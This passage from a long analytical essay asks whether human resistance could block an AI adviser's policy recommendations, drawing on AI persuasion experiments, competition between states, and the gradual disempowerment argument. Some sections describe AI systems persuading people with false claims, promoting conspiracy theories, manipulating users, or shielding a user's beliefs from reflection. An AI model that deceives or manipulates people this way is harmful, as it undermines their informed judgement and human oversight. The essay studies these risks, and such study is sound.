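AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anybody was really tempted to use the technologies. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from it. When the benefits are spread across millions of people, a technology can go unused because nobody has enough reason to push for it, and this looks like resistance, as it did with Ottoman printing.

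In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, argues that slowing down AI is more ordinary and plausible than AI researchers tend to assume, according to Matuschak's summary of the essay. If she is right, a country could limit AI advice by restricting the systems that produce it as well as by ignoring their recommendations.

### When the yearly chance is not constant

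The cases give two reasons to doubt the assumption of a constant 5% chance. First, recommendations differ. Some may have a good chance every year, while others, such as a proposal that violates a sacred value, may have almost none. Second, opponents can make a rejection harder to reverse, as when a country dismantles its reactors or passes a law against a practice. The table shows what happens if the average first-year chance is still 5% but one of these things is true.

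| Yearly chance of adoption | Unused after 20 years | Unused after 50 years | Unused after 20 years if AI doubles every chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every recommendation | 36% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% for half of them, zero for the rest | 56% | 50% | 51% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 64% | 60% | 40% |

If half the recommendations have no chance, doubling the chances hardly helps, because it makes no difference to that half and most of the others would have succeeded within 20 years anyway. After 20 years, nearly nine in ten of the recommendations still unused have no chance, so a long wait is evidence that a recommendation has poor prospects.

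When resistance hardens over time, 60% of recommendations are never adopted, even though all of them had some chance at the start. A better adviser would then help most in the first few years. A system that arrived 20 years into a dispute would start with about a 0.6% chance of adoption per year, and doubling that would raise it to only 1.2%.

The chance that a government adopts the advice can also rise. Germany changed its nuclear policy within months of the Fukushima accident, and a climate disaster might change policy on geoengineering as quickly. A highly capable AI system could have a plan ready in case a government suddenly wants advice it has ignored for years.

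### Which cases people remember

These cases can't show the average yearly chance, because people chose them for being famous. AI Impacts deliberately collects examples where resistance held. Suppose 1,000 innovations met resistance and 990 overcame it within five years. A list of the other ten would be full of struggles lasting decades, and a reader might conclude that resistance usually lasts that long.

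The bias can also run the other way. Proposals that supporters abandoned at once because of strong opposition leave few records, so historians may overlook the most complete successes of resistance. When a dispute is still going on, its length so far is only a minimum for how long it will last.

A better estimate would come from following every recommendation made at a certain time. For example, researchers could take the reports that official commissions published in 1990 and check every ten years which proposals were in force. DellaVigna and colleagues did this on a small scale with their city trials, but a 27% adoption rate for changes to letters and emails is probably a poor guide to the adoption of carbon taxes.

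### Products, recommendations and advisers

An AI adviser would produce thousands of recommendations on every subject, whereas Golden Rice is a single product and a carbon tax is a single recommendation. Resistance to one recommendation may not spread to the rest. Philippine farmers were growing genetically engineered maize on 741,000 hectares in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin, while a court kept Golden Rice out of the fields. Farmers can earn more by growing the maize, but the main benefit of Golden Rice would go to the children who eat it.

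A source of advice is also harder to block than a product. Inspectors can find a reactor or a field of rice, but they can't easily tell whether a minister asked a chatbot for help with a decision. And an adviser whose carbon tax fails can recommend something else, such as clean energy subsidies, which voters may accept more readily.

If an AI made 1,000 recommendations and each had an independent 5% chance of being adopted in the first year, about 50 would be adopted, even if some of the others met stubborn resistance. But the chances wouldn't be entirely independent, because one disastrous recommendation could make ministers suspicious of the rest, much as a nuclear accident in Japan led Germany to close reactors.

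## Whether a highly capable system could persuade its opponents

Governments may still adopt a recommendation decades after it was first made if someone persuades its opponents. In typed conversations, AI systems already shift political opinions more than champion debaters do, though most of the shift fades within a year.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often argued that conspiracy theories satisfy a need, such as for certainty or control, so evidence has little effect on believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that nobody had offered believers good enough evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes, while a comparison group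 talked with it about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

On a 0-to-100 scale, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, relative to the comparison group. The reduction in the first experiment had not faded two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the study's data, which cut the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months.

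The effect was smaller among people who most resemble entrenched opponents of a policy. In the original analysis, those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by about 6 points, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11. However, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, reduced belief even in theories with deep religious and ethnic ties.

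### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes opinions on policy, using 76,977 responses from British adults. Each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values moved them by less. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point.

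A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring adds little. In their American studies, however, interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

More powerful models may gain less persuasiveness than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stage, differed by 3.5 points.

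### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of AI against skilled human persuaders. It covers nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves, had paid time to research them and could win £1,000.

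| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead slightly. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

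So the AI seems to have won by making so many claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed down. Because people can read only so fast, it's hard to predict how much better a highly capable system would do. It could choose its facts better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much that would add.

The fourth experiment gave people £1 each and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

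In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The 2025 study found that about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

The conspiracy study's effects faded less. Perhaps people who learn that a piece of evidence was faked have little reason to believe it again, whereas support for a policy depends on arguments that people keep hearing from others. But the studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this is the reason.

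### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 study, the changes that made AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling one model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

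In the 2026 experiments that pitted AI against skilled people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version had similar effects. When instructed to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

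An honest adviser would therefore give up little persuasive power when the facts support its advice. A model limited to true statements could still mislead people by leaving out context. Honesty also depends on the developer. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, while leading models from three other companies usually complied. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

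### Beliefs, preferences, loyalties and votes

An opponent can accept the facts and still oppose the policy, as in the dispute over burial rites. A person can also change their mind about one policy and stay just as loyal to the party that opposes it.

Hause Lin and colleagues came closest to testing party loyalty, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). That was roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect", and a Trump voter who rates Harris at 14 instead of 10 will still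 vote for Trump.

Effects in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to an account republished by Brewminate, so American party loyalties may be unusually hard to shift. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the studies did not measure whether they felt any less Republican or Democratic.

Changing a legislature's vote is harder still, and none of these experiments tested it. Legislators answer to party leaders, donors and constituents, and don't just follow their own judgement. Suppose a party with 60 of 100 seats opposes a bill that the other 40 members support, and the party always votes as a bloc with its majority. If an AI converted 48% of the party, or about 29 members, most of the party would still oppose the bill, and it would fail by 60 votes to 40. With two more converts, the whole party would switch sides and the bill would pass unanimously.

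Fading matters less for a single vote, because the persuasion only has to last until members vote. But adoption requires the policy to survive, and if most of the effect is gone within ten months, the bill's supporters may have to persuade people again whenever somebody proposes repeal.

### Getting opponents to listen

In the 2026 experiments, among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. This suggests that a highly capable system could weaken resistance, but the figures may overstate how much. "Opposed" presumably includes someone who rated the proposal 45 and later rated it 55. The debaters had also picked proposals they thought they could win with, and every participant had accepted payment to take part.

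The people a government most needs to persuade may refuse to talk to the AI. Suppose 5% of 1,000 opponents agree to talk and the AI persuades 48% of them, or 24 people. An AI that persuaded everyone it talked to would persuade 50. If 20% agreed to talk, the original AI would persuade 96, assuming the additional people were equally open to persuasion. They probably wouldn't be, since the least committed opponents are likely to agree first.

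Among participants in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, political leaning and religiosity made no reliable difference to how far the AI changed their views. People who trusted AI more changed their views further in either direction. This suggests that much of the difficulty is the distrust that keeps people from taking part, though these participants had chosen theories they were unsure about. The experiments also didn't test sacred values. Settlers who become angrier when offered money for land may react no better to many facts about the benefits of a deal.

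Chatbots can influence people who would never agree to a debate. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary AI summaries of historical events can shift readers' social and political opinions, even when nobody has asked the AI to persuade them. The researchers compared GPT-4o's accounts of a labour strike and of student protests with Wikipedia's. An opponent of trade unions might ask about an old strike and become slightly less opposed after reading the answer. AI can reach many more people this way than through debates, but these readers haven't agreed to be persuaded, and the slant may be unintended.

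AI could also make people more willing to hear their opponents. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) found that AI chat suggestions made both people in a conversation more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, though the suggestions did not change anyone's policy views. This finding does not show whether people would listen to an AI that argued for their opponents' views.

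### When both sides have a persuader

Opponents of a recommendation can use AI too. Suppose each side's AI moves everyone it talks to by 12.9 points towards that side, and the effects add up. If both reach every voter, average opinion doesn't move and the existing policy stays. If the government's AI reaches 30% of voters and the opposition's reaches 20%, average opinion moves only 1.3 points towards the government. Competition between equally persuasive AIs therefore tends to favour the status quo, and the side that reaches more people has the advantage.

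Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that large companies, campaigns and states could gain influence because they can afford the best systems and deploy them widely. If everyone has the same access, power may pass to the companies that build the systems, since they decide which positions the systems can be used to argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals.

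On factual questions, the side that is right may have some advantage. After an AI had raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came last and followed an admission of deception, advantages that a rival campaign would rarely give its opponents.

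Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. Arguments for a theory made them believe it more but had little effect on whether they would post in support of it. Arguments against it cut the share willing to post in support by 24 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22. These were mock posts, but the results suggest accurate arguments could spread further than false ones, even when both are equally convincing.

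A dispute about values can't be settled by correcting a false claim. Voters also can't compare arguments if they hear only one. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

### Asking AI to protect a belief

People can also use AI to make sure nobody persuades them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman observed that hardly anyone wants a service that openly promises to lie. Even the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* meant "truth". But much of the audience for political news enjoys hearing that its own side is right.

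Shulman therefore worried about AI that gives people a respectable excuse for keeping their beliefs. A believer might reason that their religion is certainly true, so an AI that weakens people's faith must be faulty. They could then ask their own AI to help them stay faithful by managing what they read and giving them social support. An AI companion that talked with them all day could do this far more thoroughly than a newspaper. It would reason normally about whether a tap will work but differently about doctrine, and one of its first tasks would be to keep the user from thinking about how they had set it up. Later technology might even make a commitment permanent by altering moods and emotions directly.

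AI would also remove a practical limit on false beliefs. Very few scientists will defend the view that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so its supporters struggle to produce expert-sounding material. With unlimited AI labour, even a tiny sect could have a deep, consistent and attractive body of arguments for its views.

Wiblin thought that most people would find closing themselves off creepy, and that those who wanted to would go in many different directions. Shulman shared some of that hope. The practice is more dangerous when a government imposes it. A ruling party might score officials on a loyalty index and use AI to raise the scores. The officials who rose would be those who sincerely believed whatever the party currently said. Such an index would prevent accidents like the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev, who reached the top of the Soviet system while thinking that much of it was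 terrible.

Shulman's other example was Iran. If its clerics saw that some AIs weakened users' faith and others strengthened it, they might quickly restrict the first kind and promote the second. The clerics would also use the approved systems themselves. As they competed to look more loyal than one another, the leadership could become more extreme than any of its members had intended.

This resistance would be stronger than the historical kinds. A ruler who blocks railways eventually dies, but an AI that shaped each successor to hold the same belief could keep the yearly chance of change close to zero. Shulman offered only partial remedies. Researchers could explain the danger so that authoritarian leaders don't delude themselves by accident, and companies could refuse to supply models for propaganda. Neither would stop a regime that wanted the delusion and had a powerful open-source model,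 which anyone can run.

Even so, he expects AI to leave people much better informed overall. He called the current evidence mixed, so he is judging which of two tendencies will be stronger.

### Whether honest advice would win on its record

The hopeful view depends on people being able to see which systems are accurate. Shulman gave the example of *New York Times* readers, many of whom want articles to flatter their politics but also value accuracy. Clearer evidence about which sources are accurate should pull some of them towards those sources. A protective AI is also vulnerable because its user relies on it for medical, legal and household questions, where mistakes soon become obvious, and may wonder why it handles politics so differently.

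That pressure is greatest when a mistaken belief harms the person who holds it. A farmer who trusts a bad weather forecast can lose the crop. A voter who is wrong about a carbon tax loses almost nothing, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, but might lose friends by admitting the error. An honest adviser's record should therefore persuade farmers choosing when to plant before it persuades voters in a long political dispute.

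A government falls between the two. It can lose a war or an election through bad advice, but its leaders may be out of office before a mistaken pension policy does its damage. A track record also can't persuade people whose AI hides it from them.

### Argument and manipulation

A sound argument would still convince people if they understood how the persuader had chosen and presented it, while manipulation depends on their not understanding this. A rough test is to tell people afterwards exactly what happened and see whether they keep their new opinion. The corrections by Costello and colleagues came close to this. People the AI had misled dropped their new belief, while people it had talked out of a theory kept their doubts.

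Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* notes that both 2025 studies traced the AI's persuasive effect mainly to the number of factual claims it made. Most of the persuasion therefore doesn't look like a psychological trick. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, far too fast to check. Hackenburg and colleagues can't rule out that a long list of claims persuades partly because it makes the case look strong. If so, even an AI that said only true things could persuade people by overwhelming them.

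An AI might still get a recommendation adopted by manipulating people, and a good epidemic plan would save as many lives as if they had been persuaded honestly. Much ordinary political advertising is also misleading, so an AI that manipulated people only a little might be an improvement. If the question is only whether resistance can block advice, then manipulating a majority into agreement counts as overcoming resistance.

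It wouldn't answer the objections of the people who were resisting, though. Those who suspected the adviser of having its own agenda would have been right, and those who opposed the policy because of their values would have received no reason to think those values were mistaken. Estlund asks for a justification that reasonable citizens can accept, and changing citizens until they accept a policy doesn't provide that justification.

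Shulman's case would also be weaker, because he expects AI to improve government by helping good advice win. Suppose good proposals gain public support 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, so that support is useful evidence that a proposal is good. If a manipulative AI can win support for 90% of its proposals whatever their quality, support is no longer evidence of quality, and a government that relied on opposition to expose its mistakes would face very little opposition.

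## Competition from those who take the advice

Opponents of a recommendation can lose even if they never change their minds, because others can follow it and benefit. States, parties and firms that use a more effective practice tend to gain ground on those that don't, which is called selection pressure. If this pressure is strong, resistance can block AI policy advice only by holding almost everywhere, because adoption needs only one place to start.

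### Leaders who don't need to convince anyone

The place that takes the advice could be a single leader's office. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman stressed that his examples involve people who already hold power. A president can use an AI that his allies built, or at least audited, even if half the country distrusts it.

Shulman thought that AI would also help such a leader get his decisions carried out. Trump wanted a faster vaccine, but he didn't understand all the technology and couldn't hire enough experts he trusted to oversee every stage. AI could do that work, and might tell him that a commission had gone home for the weekend when it could have decided three days earlier, or that a particular official needed replacing.

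A leader can get around resistance quickly by acting alone on AI advice, but only for decisions the leader controls. A president can hurry an agency but can't impose a carbon tax that Congress rejects. Officials' reluctance also sometimes protects the public. Democracies survive partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to join a coup, and Shulman warns that AI could replace those people. He wants AI systems to have built-in rules against helping with a coup, and he wants changes to those rules to require broad support. When a leader acts alone on AI advice, few people can stop a bad recommendation.

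### Parties and the voters who consult an adviser

If 5% of voters could swing an election, as Shulman claims, parties also have a reason to compete for voters who follow AI advice. Suppose 1,000 people vote. Party A has 480 loyal supporters, party B has 470, and the other 50 choose whichever party an AI adviser rates higher. If A promises a reform that the adviser recommends and B opposes it, those 50 vote for A, which wins by 530 to 470.

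Some of A's supporters may hate the reform, though. If more than 60 of them stay at home, A loses despite winning all 50 of the voters who follow the adviser. A also loses if more than 30 of its supporters switch to B. Those 50 voters also can't change the result where one party's loyal supporters outnumber the other's by more than 50.

B may promise the reform as well. The 50 then have no reason to prefer A, but the reform should pass whoever wins. A recommendation could spread to both parties this way even if 95% of voters never consulted an AI.

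Sometimes a party would gain directly from following the advice. Shulman imagined Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company, telling sceptical Republicans that opposition to vaccines was hurting their side because it killed a disproportionate number of conservative voters. A campaign strategist might find this convincing, but a candidate who first has to win a primary among people who distrust vaccines might agree in private and not say so publicly.

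### Dafoe's account of competition between societies

Allan Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition forces whole societies to adopt new technology. Some scholars had written as if technology drives history by its own logic, and a later generation replied that people make the decisions. In one image of the second view, technology merely opens a door. Dafoe's answer, which he repeated in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, is that competition "forces us through".

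In Dafoe's account, many groups can ignore a new technology when it first appears. But if one group uses it and becomes richer or better armed, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Dafoe applies this to whole ways of living, so competition can select institutions as well as machines. Local ideas and customs matter a great deal in the short run, but only within the limits that competition sets.

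Governments often adapt before a rival forces them to. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane to see which ones crash. A government can work out what a stronger neighbour might do and reform in time. This makes the theory hard to test, because a government that reforms out of fear looks much like one that reforms because its leaders admire national greatness.

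Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers, who governed for roughly 250 years, brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Japan didn't give up guns as completely as Dafoe suggests, since farmers kept using them to scare off animals. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within 15 years the Tokugawa regime had fallen, and the new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry.

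Japan's choice therefore lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Wiblin pointed out that the sea had protected it, whereas a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner. The argument holds only if rivals gain real strength from whatever a country refuses and are able and willing to use that strength against it.

Those conditions are weaker today. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, and Wiblin doubts that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe replies that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. Economic and military pressure can also work together. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on Britain's local electricity systems, which suited the country's idea of democracy but gave way to a national grid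 once they became too expensive. He adds that a crisis caused by conflict often drives such changes.

*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways and concludes that more paths are viable than people tend to assume. This counts against treating any one path as inevitable, but it doesn't refute Dafoe, since isolated societies would face little competition.

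Competition also favors policies that make a society stronger, whether or not they make its people better off. Dafoe notes that farming spread even though the health and welfare of the median person probably fell after its invention. An AI's advice to double the army could spread between rival states just as easily as its advice to vaccinate children, even if the larger armies left everyone worse off.

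### What the advice has to be worth

The amount of growth AI advice would add is unknown, so the table shows several possibilities. In each, one country refuses the advice and grows at 2% a year, while another takes it and grows faster. The second column assumes the two economies start at the same size.

| Growth with the advice | Years until the adopter is twice the refuser's size | Years to catch up with a refuser that starts ten times larger |
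|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | About 700 | About 2,350 |
| 2.5% | 142 | 471 |
| 4% | 36 | 119 |
| 12% | 7 | 25 |

At 4% a year, a minister could refuse the advice for most of her career before the other country's economy became twice as large. At 12%, the doubling would take less than two five-year parliaments. The selection argument is therefore strong if AI advice transforms an economy and weak if it only makes government somewhat more competent.

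Much policy advice wouldn't raise growth permanently. A better tax code might make a country 5% richer but leave it growing at 2% a year as before. A rival that refused the same reform would stay about two and a half years behind. It would take about 14 such reforms to make one country twice as rich as the other. A highly capable AI system might find that many, and if it kept finding more, the effect would look like permanently faster growth.

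Some advice creates almost no competitive pressure. The burial ban in the earlier example would save 1,000 life-years, which is one ten-thousandth of the life-years that a country of 10 million lives through in a year. A country that kept its burial rites would not fall noticeably behind its rivals. If opening shops on the day of rest raised output by 0.5%, a country that kept them shut would be three months behind. Rules about worship may not affect output at all. Abortion law can influence birth rates and women's careers, but any effect on national power would probably take decades to appear.

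Other moral disputes are more exposed to competition. A country that bars women from most professions gives up the work of many of its ablest people, and its rivals can benefit from that without sharing its values or disputing them.

A government can also follow an AI's advice on ports and ignore its advice on worship, and ignoring the advice on worship gives its rivals no advantage. But if its clergy object to any machine advising ministers, the government also loses the advice on ports, which its rivals can still use. Competition should therefore weaken a general objection to AI advisers sooner than it weakens an objection to one religious or moral policy.

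### Gradual disempowerment

Competition may change who has power as well as which policies a country follows. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks democracy spread through competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. If AI could do citizens' work and fighting, a government would lose that reason to share power with them.

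Duvenaud co-wrote the paper that made this argument known under the name "gradual disempowerment". Its conference version, *Position* (2025), argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power, because machines would outcompete them in almost every role, from economic work and decision-making to art and companionship.

The pressures could reinforce one another. Suppose a town requires human officials to decide every building permit. Firms move to places where an AI answers in minutes, and the town loses the taxes that paid for the officials. Its young people, who get much of their news and company from AI, see no point in the rule and vote to end it, although nobody has answered the town's objections to using AI.

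*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in business. Firms replace human managers with AI because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage. The faster pace then requires more AI, and eventually people lose the skills they would need to take back control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an earlier stage, in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A minister who relies on an AI adviser is part of such a team.

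People might not notice some cultural changes caused by AI. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), culture shapes what people want, so such a change may never produce the sense of loss that would make them resist it. This claim is hard to test, because a survey finding that people were happy with the change could mean either that the change was good or that it had already altered what they valued.

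The most direct criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), whose *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the gradual disempowerment argument includes only the feedback that speeds the process up. The argument leaves out people who would see what was happening and organise against it, so in its account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The town in the example might join other towns in taxing the firms that left, or help elect a national government that required human officials everywhere.

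Jedlička also argues that expectations can cause a crisis before the technology does. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that believed its rivals were about to gain from AI advice might rush to adopt mediocre advice, while citizens who feared losing their say might force a ban on a useful system. This is a good reason to expect conflict, though opponents can organise and still lose.

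*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares the pressure to compete with leaders' selfish reasons for keeping control. It finds the argument much less convincing if AI systems do what their owners want. Defenders of the argument can reply that leaders who put control ahead of competitiveness will struggle to stay in power.

Competitive pressure to drop a rule requiring human approval for major decisions depends on how much the rule slows growth. If it cut a country's annual growth from 2.1% to 2%, a rival without the rule would need about 700 years to double in size relative to that country, so leaders could easily keep it. If it cut growth from 12% to 2%, the rival would need about seven years. The rule would probably slow growth more as AI systems became faster and more capable, because people would hold up more decisions and improve fewer of them.

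### Agreements to hold back

Rivals could escape this pressure by agreeing that none of them will use certain systems, but they would have to detect cheating early. If one country cheated and grew at 4% a year while the other grew at 2%, it would be about 10% ahead after five years. If it grew at 12%, it would be about 60% ahead, and the other country might discover the cheating too late to respond.

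A minister's use of AI is hard to detect, so a treaty would be more likely to work if it limited the large data centres that train and run the most capable systems. Shulman compared restrictions on military AI to a ban on nuclear weapons, which would need a system that could stop any attempt to break it.

Shulman was sceptical of AI companies voluntarily pausing their research, partly because of timing. Once AI can automate much of its own improvement, having six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter enormously. Clear evidence of that ability would also increase political support for a pause, and companies that paused early might be less willing to pause again. Shulman saw a stronger case for binding international controls when AI was closer to having that ability. But the reward for cheating would also be greatest then, so governments might need to negotiate the agreement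 and build the inspection system years before they wanted to use them.

The two leading AI powers had given little sign of wanting to hold back. Jedlička reports that the US administration sees its technology industry as critical to maintaining the country's AI lead and military dominance. China is also putting vast state resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. Each government fears the other and so is reluctant to slow down alone, but the same fear could make it welcome a limit it could verify.

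AI might make such agreements easier. Shulman expects it to help countries work out deals, and he thinks AI systems could be more transparent than people, so governments could let one another verify how a system works. A highly capable AI adviser might even recommend a treaty restricting systems like itself.

### Dominant powers and imitation

Resistance could also hold without an agreement if the country or bloc that refused the advice was much larger than its rivals. The table shows that a refuser ten times larger than an adopter would stay ahead for 119 years if the adopter grew at 4% a year. If the adopter grew at 12%, size would protect the refuser for only 25 years, and for less if the adopter turned its new wealth into weapons. The refuser could also use trade sanctions to reduce what the adopter gained.

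A smaller country could wait for its rivals to try the advice and then copy whatever worked. Suppose the copier is always three years behind. If both economies grow at 4% a year, the copier's is 11% smaller than the leader's, and if both grow at 12%, it is 29% smaller. The percentage gap stays constant in both cases, so competition might never force the country to accept an AI adviser.

A government that copied its neighbour's AI-designed pension reform would still be following AI advice, even if it refused to consult an AI itself. Copying also works poorly when the advice is secret or urgent. A new virus, for example, would reach a country before it could see whether its neighbour's plan had worked.

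### Backlash after failures

Following AI advice might sometimes lead to disaster. In the table, a country growing at 4% takes 36 years to double in size relative to one growing at 2%. If bad advice halved its economy once in that time, it would lose the whole advantage. At 12% growth, erasing the advantage would take a disaster of that size about every seven years. Countries that refused the advice would do better in the long run only if disasters were larger or more frequent than this.

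Public opinion could turn against AI advice after a much smaller failure. Jedlička points out that a single catastrophe can permanently change a society's course, and voters may remember one terrible year better than 20 years of slightly faster growth. If only one country gave up AI advice, its rivals would keep the benefits, and it would face growing pressure to return. The backlash would be more likely to last if it spread to the rivals too, as fear of nuclear power spread from Japan to Germany after Fukushima.
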